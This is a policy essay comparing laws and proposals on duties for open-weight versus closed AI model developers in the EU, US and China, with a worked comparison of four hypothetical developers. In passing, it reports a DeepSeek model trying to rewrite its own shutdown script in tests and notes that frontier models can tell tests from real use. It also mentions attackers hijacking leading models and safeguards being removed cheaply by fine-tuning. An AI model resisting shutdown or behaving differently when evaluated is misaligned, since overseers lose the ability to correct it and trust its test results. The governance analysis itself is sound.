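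It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the models themselves. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights consists of numbers that code uses. It also defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and a developer that releases only weights may not share any. A finished product such as a coding assistant is software whatever model it contains, and its manufacturer must exercise due diligence over third-party components. The Digital Omnibus supports this reading for systems, since it confirms that high-risk AI systems can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act.

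If regulators did apply the Act to weights, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would be hard to interpret. Attackers hijacked all 13 leading models in the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Read literally, the rule might keep every such model off the market. A workable version would require models to resist known attacks that comparable models withstand.

The new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products, including software and AI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

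The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model would normally be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to sell cloud services might not be. If a manufacturer builds the volunteer's software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for the software's defects. Gomes also expects companies that deploy modified models to face claims under the directive.

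A manufacturer's liability also depends on its control over a product after release. It can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a security update, that was within its control. A closed provider can therefore still be liable for defects that arise after release, but courts will have to decide how much control an open developer has over copies it can't update.

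Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damaged property or lost data. If an attacker used a defective model to shut down a hospital's network, injured patients might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The directive makes one concession to small firms. When a manufacturer uses a small firm's software as a component, the two can agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment of damages from the small firm.

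### California and New York

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. It has been in effect since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law relies on disclosure, requiring each developer to publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

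Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 treats open and closed developers alike, because making a model available for others to use, change or copy counts as deploying it. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, and the word "unreleased" keeps the law from implying that all weights must stay secret. SB 53 also does not cover dangerous information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere, which is a simple version of marginal risk.

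Under SB 53, large developers write their own frameworks. A developer that commits to little can therefore break few commitments, and the law does not require it to test its model with the changes an attacker might make. SB 53 makes open and closed developers' precautions easier to compare, but it sets no minimum for either.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought the two closer. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

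Both laws use revenue to decide who owes the most, and neither covers a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary agreements and export controls. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. When the White House invited submissions in August, it left out open models.

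That omission is hard to justify on security grounds, because open developers can't correct a model after release. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the campaign for open weights had gone too far. It called a ban on open models a terrible idea, but said they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, since their ordinary use poses foreseeable dangers too.

Export controls have so far put more pressure on closed developers than on open ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

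American export rules generally don't cover published software and technology. Just Security notes that the Biden administration's AI export framework, since withdrawn, also excluded open models. One reason for such an exemption is that the government can't control who downloads a public file. But it also creates a bad incentive, because a company that needs a licence to sell access abroad might avoid the requirement by publishing the weights.

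The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published model weights. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that publishes weights can form a safety team and hire an auditor as easily as a closed company can, so these commitments show that some common duties are practical. They don't cover developers that haven't signed, and it is hard to say how demanding they are until the minimum standards appear.

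### China

China's main binding rules apply to services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public there. Moonshot and Z.ai, which host their own models, therefore have duties that a laboratory might avoid by publishing only weights.

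TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued guidance on publishing model weights. According to Tse and colleagues, the guidance recommends that open-source developers and communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. It leaves developers to decide what to test and when to hold back a model.

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI is stricter in principle. In it, they argue that developers of open models should set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

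### Is publishing weights protected speech?

An American developer might argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the publication of model weights. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. The government classified the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish it, so he sued. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

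The ruling is well known but weak as precedent, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules before the court could decide again. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government can regulate computer code even when it is protected as speech. Nobel and colleagues cite a case in which a New York court barred publication of a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. The appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that code can be speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

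Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. The Bernstein panel stressed that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to one another, and said it was not holding that all software is expressive. No person writes a model's weights or reads them as text. But researchers study weights, and publishing them is one way to share scientific work. Courts have yet to settle whether weights are protected speech.

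The objection is strongest against a law that requires permission to publish. AI Frontiers describes proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. In its view, these proposals would make it a crime to upload or even download the others. A requirement to use a safe file format or run a test before release restricts much less expression and would be easier to defend. A duty to publish test results raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. However, courts often let the government require factual disclosures about commercial products.

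Lawsuits over harm raise the issue too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), another appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. That publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Neither case settles how far negligence law can reach, because a careless AI developer does not intend to help criminals and a model that attacks a network does more than inform its reader.

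### Foreign developers and copies already out

A country can't easily enforce a duty against a developer that has no staff, money or customers there. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that make models available in the EU, including by download, and normally requires them to appoint a representative there. Open developers don't have to appoint one unless their models pose systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and resign if the developer breaks its obligations. The EU may therefore have nobody local to contact about a small foreign developer of open models.

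Fines work best against companies that want to do business in Europe. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models, so losing European customers would hurt them, but a group that only publishes model files could ignore a fine. The Commission's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

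Regulators can put pressure on companies that are easier to reach than a model's anonymous author, such as large hosting sites, which can remove a model faster than a court can find the author. In July 2026 the Commission said it was examining a report that Hugging Face gave people access to tools for making sexual abuse images (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Khawam thinks export controls can still help after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints.

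Gomes warns that restrictions can push people towards places that nobody supervises. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free programs let people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. If a government blocked a monitored host, some users would move to an offshore one or run the model at home. This is a good argument against banning access without offering an alternative, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test models before release, because users have little reason to avoid a model that its developer has tested.

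The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance. An open developer willing to comply can still write missing documentation for such a model, but it can't add a safeguard to every copy already downloaded.

### How the laws compare

The last column of the table shows which reading of "the same duty" each law comes closest to: identical measures, one standard or different standards.

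| Law or framework | Who is covered | What it requires | What openness changes | What size changes | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Developers of models above about 10²³ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Removes most documentation duties | Little | Different standards |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations or designated by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No exemption, but the code ends weight protection on publication | Little | One standard |
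| AI Act, ban on sexual images | Anyone who markets or misuses such a system | Reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Affects which corrections are reasonable | Doesn't lift the ban | One standard |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices; reach over bare weights unclear | Secure design, repairs, reporting | Exempts unmonetised software; lighter duties for stewards | Some help with paperwork | Different standards |
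| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Compensation without proof of carelessness | Exempts only non-commercial open-source software | Small component makers can agree a waiver | Different standards, based on commerce |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure and incident reports | Almost nothing | Fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Identical measures |
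| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Reasonable care, including over modified copies | Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | Cost threshold spares small developers | One standard |
| Federal testing framework | Companies that volunteer | Government access before release | Leaves open models out | Concerns only the most capable models | Different standards |
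| White House accord | Companies that sign | Safety teams and outside auditors | Nothing in these two commitments | Signatories are large companies | Identical measures |
| Chinese rules | Public services; guidance for open developers | Binding duties for services, recommendations for releases | Publishing weights alone attracts mostly guidance | Little | Different standards |

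## Proposals for scaling the duty, tested on four developers

Current laws mostly scale a developer's duties by how much computing power it used, how much money it earns, or whether it sells the model. None of these measures how dangerous a particular release is. Most proposals for open models would scale duties by risk instead, and many start from marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

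### What a release adds

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, set out a detailed definition in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counts a risk of publishing weights as marginal only if that risk is greater than the risk from each of these:

- similar models whose weights stay closed
- other technology, such as search engines, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters
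- open-weight models that are already out

The comparison protects open developers from pointless rules. If people can already find an explanation with a search engine, forbidding an open model to provide it would burden honest users without hindering attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise treats marginal risk as a way to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. But NTIA warned against publishing an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

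It makes more sense to compare an open model with what attackers can get out of closed models than with everything closed models can do, because an ability that attackers can't reach does them no good. Suppose the best closed model can plan attacks on company networks, but its provider's filters stop 95% of attempts to use it that way. An equally able open model would add a lot to what attackers can do, even though it can do nothing the closed model can't.

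A model's marginal risk can also be small when the existing risk is already large. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology know-how. Other leading open models did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b seemed to add little risk. Yet the best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

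### How small additions accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by no more than a tenth of its current level. If the chance starts at 1% and every developer obeys the rule, ten releases at that limit still raise it to about 2.6%, and twenty raise it to about 6.7%.

The *International AI Safety Report* proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable, and then measuring each addition against that limit. With a limit of 2%, the first seven releases could go ahead. The eighth could not, because it would take the total over the limit, even though this may seem unfair to a developer whose model raises the risk by the same tenth as the others.

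If hospitals and power companies repaired enough weaknesses to halve the chance of a disaster, more releases would fit under the limit. But nobody can measure such a chance to within a tenth, so any real limit would have to be based on something testers can observe, such as how much of a simulated attack a model completes.

### NTIA's advice to monitor first

In 2024 NTIA had to advise the US government on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and a ban would have stopped much of the research needed to decide. NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and act if a risk passed its threshold.

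NTIA wanted officials to track how long new abilities take to get from closed models to open ones, which it called the "policymaking runway". The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber abilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Few legislatures can pass a law in that time. NTIA also saw a weakness in its plan. Most research covers models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release.

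President Trump rescinded the executive order behind NTIA's report in January 2025. Federal testers have since examined open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which is part of what NTIA wanted. But the administration's review of frontier models reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

### Scaling by closeness to the frontier

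The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 covers only open models that approach or match the most capable models in some dangerous field. In it, Tse and colleagues set thresholds by weighing four factors together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people run the model and under what rules
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do once a skilled attacker has retrained it
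- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing weights makes the first two worse, because the developer can't control who runs the model or where. A professional team may also remove the safeguards and share the result, allowing unskilled criminals to use it.

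An open model therefore reaches the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For example, testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If that test were used to set limits, a closed provider might be allowed to offer a model that completes 20 steps, because its filters would stop most attackers, while an open developer might be allowed to release only a model that completes 12 or fewer (both limits are invented).

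The result places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release a green model with documentation, basic safety practices and a way to collect feedback. It releases a yellow model in stages or gives access only to vetted people, and it suspends the release of a red one.

Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk to decide how much checking a model needs. An open model that outperforms the closed frontier would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one that equals it would need standard tests. A model well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

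Testing requirements measured from the frontier can loosen as the frontier advances. A model that can break into a poorly defended network might need standard tests this year but only a simplified evaluation next year, even if such networks are no better defended. The framework partly guards against this because its red zone depends on fixed unacceptable outcomes and developers are supposed to review the cumulative trend periodically.

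It is also unclear whose resilience counts, since people can download the same file in countries with well-defended hospitals and in countries without them. Because developers weigh the four factors by overall judgement, two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, would judge its own releases.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 turns a similar idea into a company rule. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into one of three levels:

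- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish their weights after its usual safety evaluation.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open model but fall short of the frontier. They need an extra analysis of how close they come to fixed red lines, and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if the analysis shows an ample margin of safety.

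DeepSeek grades a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as 赵 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. A model that is mediocre overall but very good at hacking would still get the strict treatment. When the company tests models meant for open release, it leaves out the filters used in its own service. A recent Concordia AI finding suggests why, since a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

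L1 is the weak point because it lets a rival's release raise the level of danger that new models are compared against. If a rival recklessly publishes a dangerous model in March, DeepSeek can publish one almost as dangerous in April without the red-line analysis. Outsiders also can't easily hold the company to its policy. 观察者网 noted in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

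### Scaling by proof of safety

In *Beyond the Binary*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of openness that depend on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Most models could stay fully open. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, the developer might give the weights only to verified researchers, as medical databases already do with sensitive records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. A model that fits no safe tier "must not be released at all".

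Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want government safety institutes to set the standards. One reason is that OpenAI published gpt-oss after finding it not much more dangerous than existing models, a comparison they call "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

The proposal avoids a gradual rise in accepted risk, because a developer can't justify its model by pointing to somebody else's. But it leaves the limits between tiers to the institutes, and its effect would depend largely on how strict those limits were. If "demonstrated safety" meant proving that a model will never help anyone do harm, every capable model would end up in the closed tier, because no developer can prove that.

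### The same rules for open and closed models

David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work at Meta, rejects any exemption for open models. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), he explains that he set out to find rules specifically for open models and concluded that nearly all of them also made sense for closed models, whose developers would find them easier to follow.

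Harris does accept tiers. He would class a model as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data
- a training cost above $100,000
- more than 10 billion parameters
- better results than current models on standard tests of ability or risk
- the ability to make highly realistic images, audio or video

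Developers of such models would have to register them, assess their risks and submit to independent audits. A regulator could block a release and revoke the licence of a developer that repeatedly broke the rules. Harris would also pause all new open releases of powerful models until removing their safeguards cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. He wants developers and hosting sites to share liability for negligence and foreseeable misuse.

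Harris's criteria date from 2023, when a model with 10 billion parameters counted as larger than it does now, and he wanted a standards body to keep adjusting them. Size was a poor guide to risk even then. NTIA noted in 2024 that people made sexual abuse images with open models far below that threshold, though his criterion for realistic images might cover those models.

### Four developers

The proposals are easier to compare on particular cases. Here are four invented developers:

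- A student spends $100 on fine-tuning a small open model, with 4 billion parameters, to write better Welsh. She publishes the weights.
- A non-profit spends $1.5 million on training a model with 30 billion parameters from scratch. It is useful for research but far behind the frontier, and the non-profit wants to publish it.
- A large company wants to publish the weights of a model that is as good at hacking and biology as any in the world.
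- A closed laboratory has an equally capable model and sells access to it.

The table shows what each would have to do under the three main proposals.

| Developer and duty | Harris | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: test | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Student: document | Training data, and failures found later | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
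| Student: withhold | The model, if its output has no robust watermark | Nothing | Nothing |
| Non-profit: test | Full risk assessment, with outside testers | Enough to show that release is safe | Simplified evaluation |
| Non-profit: document | Registration, audit and training data | Evidence of safety | Basic model documentation |
| Non-profit: withhold | Weights, while safeguards are cheap to remove | Nothing, if the evidence is good | Nothing |
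| Large company: test | Same as the non-profit | Threat scenarios set by safety institutes | Standard tests, plus the worst version an attacker could make |
| Large company: document | Same as the non-profit | Evidence of safety | Detailed model card and technical report |
| Large company: withhold | Same as the non-profit | Weights from all but verified researchers, unless shown to be safe | Weights during staged release, or entirely in the red zone |
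| Closed laboratory: test | Same as the large company | Nothing specific | The model as customers get it, with its filters |
| Closed laboratory: document | Same as the large company | Nothing specific | Model card |
| Closed laboratory: withhold | The launch, until a regulator is satisfied | Weights | Weights, and access from customers who fail identity checks |

Only Harris proposes a liability rule, which would make all four developers liable for negligence and foreseeable misuse. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question, and the Centre for Future Generations proposes no liability rule. Under either of those two proposals, ordinary negligence law would still apply unless legislators added a liability shield.

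Oddly, Harris's proposal is strictest where the danger is smallest. He writes that not all open models pose a threat, but his watermark rule covers all AI systems, and models without a robust watermark would have to be removed from sites such as Hugging Face. He knew of no open developer that had a watermark users couldn't easily disable. Read literally, his rule would stop the student from publishing her Welsh model.

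The other proposals give her no specific duties, which is too little. Tse and colleagues themselves point out that fine-tuning on harmless text can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. She could check for this by giving the model the same hundred harmful requests before and after her training. Requiring her to simulate an attacker as well would be unreasonable, since Casper and colleagues note that the computing power needed for such tests is a particular obstacle to running them on many models.

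The proposals disagree most about the non-profit. It meets two of Harris's criteria, so it would have to wait to release its model until removing the safeguards cost nearly as much as the $1.5 million spent on training. Removing them from a larger model once cost less than $200, and no known method raises the cost that much. Tse and colleagues would require only a simplified evaluation of the same model. Testing the model for a few days with its refusals removed would be a better guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon than its training cost or its distance from the frontier, neither of which settles the question.

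The large company and the closed laboratory have equally capable models, and Harris would give them the same rules, but in practice the laboratory could launch after its audit, while the company probably could not publish its weights. Under the other two proposals, the company would most likely share its weights with vetted researchers first. Amodei would have both models tested before release. Buytaert would let a government block the company only on clear evidence of catastrophic harm. They disagree mainly about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Buytaert's standard would then favour publishing, while the Centre for Future Generations and Harris would keep the weights private.

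NTIA's plan would have given the closed laboratory a separate role in helping the government prepare for more capable open models. NTIA wanted audits of the most capable closed models in particular, because open models may be able to do the same things within months.

### A basic duty for all four

Some precautions make sense for every one of these developers:

- Publish or load model files only in a format that can't carry program code, or scan them first.
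- Run free public tests for known flaws that could do serious harm, including a short screening for dangerous abilities.
- Tell users what the model is built on, what the tests showed and which flaws remain.
- Give people a way to report new flaws, then correct them or warn users as far as possible.
- Hold the model back if the tests reveal a grave danger that nobody downstream can guard against.

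The student could do this in an afternoon. If the developer of her base model has screened it for dangerous abilities, she can rely on that result and check only what her own training changed. The non-profit cannot rely on anyone else's results, so it would need several days. The closed laboratory would hold the model back by postponing the launch, and would correct a flaw by changing the model for every customer.

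Developers whose models fail the screening would owe additional duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that open developers run the same tests as closed ones, plus tests that account for fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The large company would have to build the most dangerous version of its model that an attacker could, bring in outside testers and release the model in stages. The closed laboratory would have to guard its weights and show that its filters work. Both should have filtered dangerous biological information out of their training data, unless the closed laboratory could show that its other protections were enough.

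These heavier duties should depend on whether a model can do certain things, such as guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, not on how it ranks against other models. Duties based on rank would lapse as better models appeared. Marginal risk is more useful for choosing the response. If anyone can already get the same help from a free model, withholding another achieves less, and the money may be better spent on defences.

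Regulators can consider cost at the same point. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* explains the principle that a regulator should accept the least burdensome of several equally effective tests. It calls for researchers to publish how effective and how burdensome their tests are, so regulators can compare them. A $500 test could then replace a $20,000 one for everybody, but only if it found the same flaws.

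### Would the floor turn into a licence?

Defenders of open models can object that any minimum requirement will grow. Once a law requires tests, somebody has to decide whether they were good enough, and the simplest way is to make developers submit the results before publishing. Each accident then leads to another required test. Eventually the student needs official permission to share her Welsh model, and she gives up. This fear is plausible, because Harris began by looking for sensible rules and ended up proposing registration, licences and a power to block releases.

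But a duty of care doesn't require developers to get permission. People can make and sell chairs without asking the government, though they are liable if a chair collapses because they were careless. The student could likewise check her model, publish it and hear from the authorities only if something went wrong. Legislators could rule out any requirement for prior approval of models that pass the screening, and require a new law to lengthen the list.

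American legislators also have a constitutional reason to draft these rules carefully. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime for weights needs free-speech protections. Recent debates in California suggest that careful drafting is possible. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open-source developers there pointed out rules that assumed central control of a product and won changes that kept the safety goals.

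The more realistic danger may be that hosting sites, rather than the government, impose what amounts to a licence. If legislators made sites liable for the models they carry, as Harris suggests, a site might protect itself by requiring an outside audit from every developer. That would keep the student out as surely as a government licence. An automatic file check would be tolerable, because she could fix a rejected file in minutes.

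### Would the floor be too low?

People who fear a catastrophe can object that the large company might use a safe file format, run the public tests, write an honest model card and still publish a model that helps a novice spread a deadly virus. The duty to hold back a gravely dangerous model would forbid this, but the company itself would decide whether its model was that dangerous, with a great deal of money at stake. If disaster followed, it could cite the official list in court as evidence that it had been careful.

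Several proposals would take the decision away from the company. Anthropic's draft law would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI has asked Congress for rules that depend on a model's capabilities.

The basic duty complements such rules because its screening identifies the developers who should face them, including any that a threshold based on computing power would miss. Legislators should also make clear that following the basic list is no defence for publishing a model that failed the screening.

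All this depends on honest and competent screening. A developer could screen badly or hide the result, and Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This matters little for the student's model, but a mistake with a model near the frontier could be permanent, so someone independent of the company must also test such a model before the public can download the weights.
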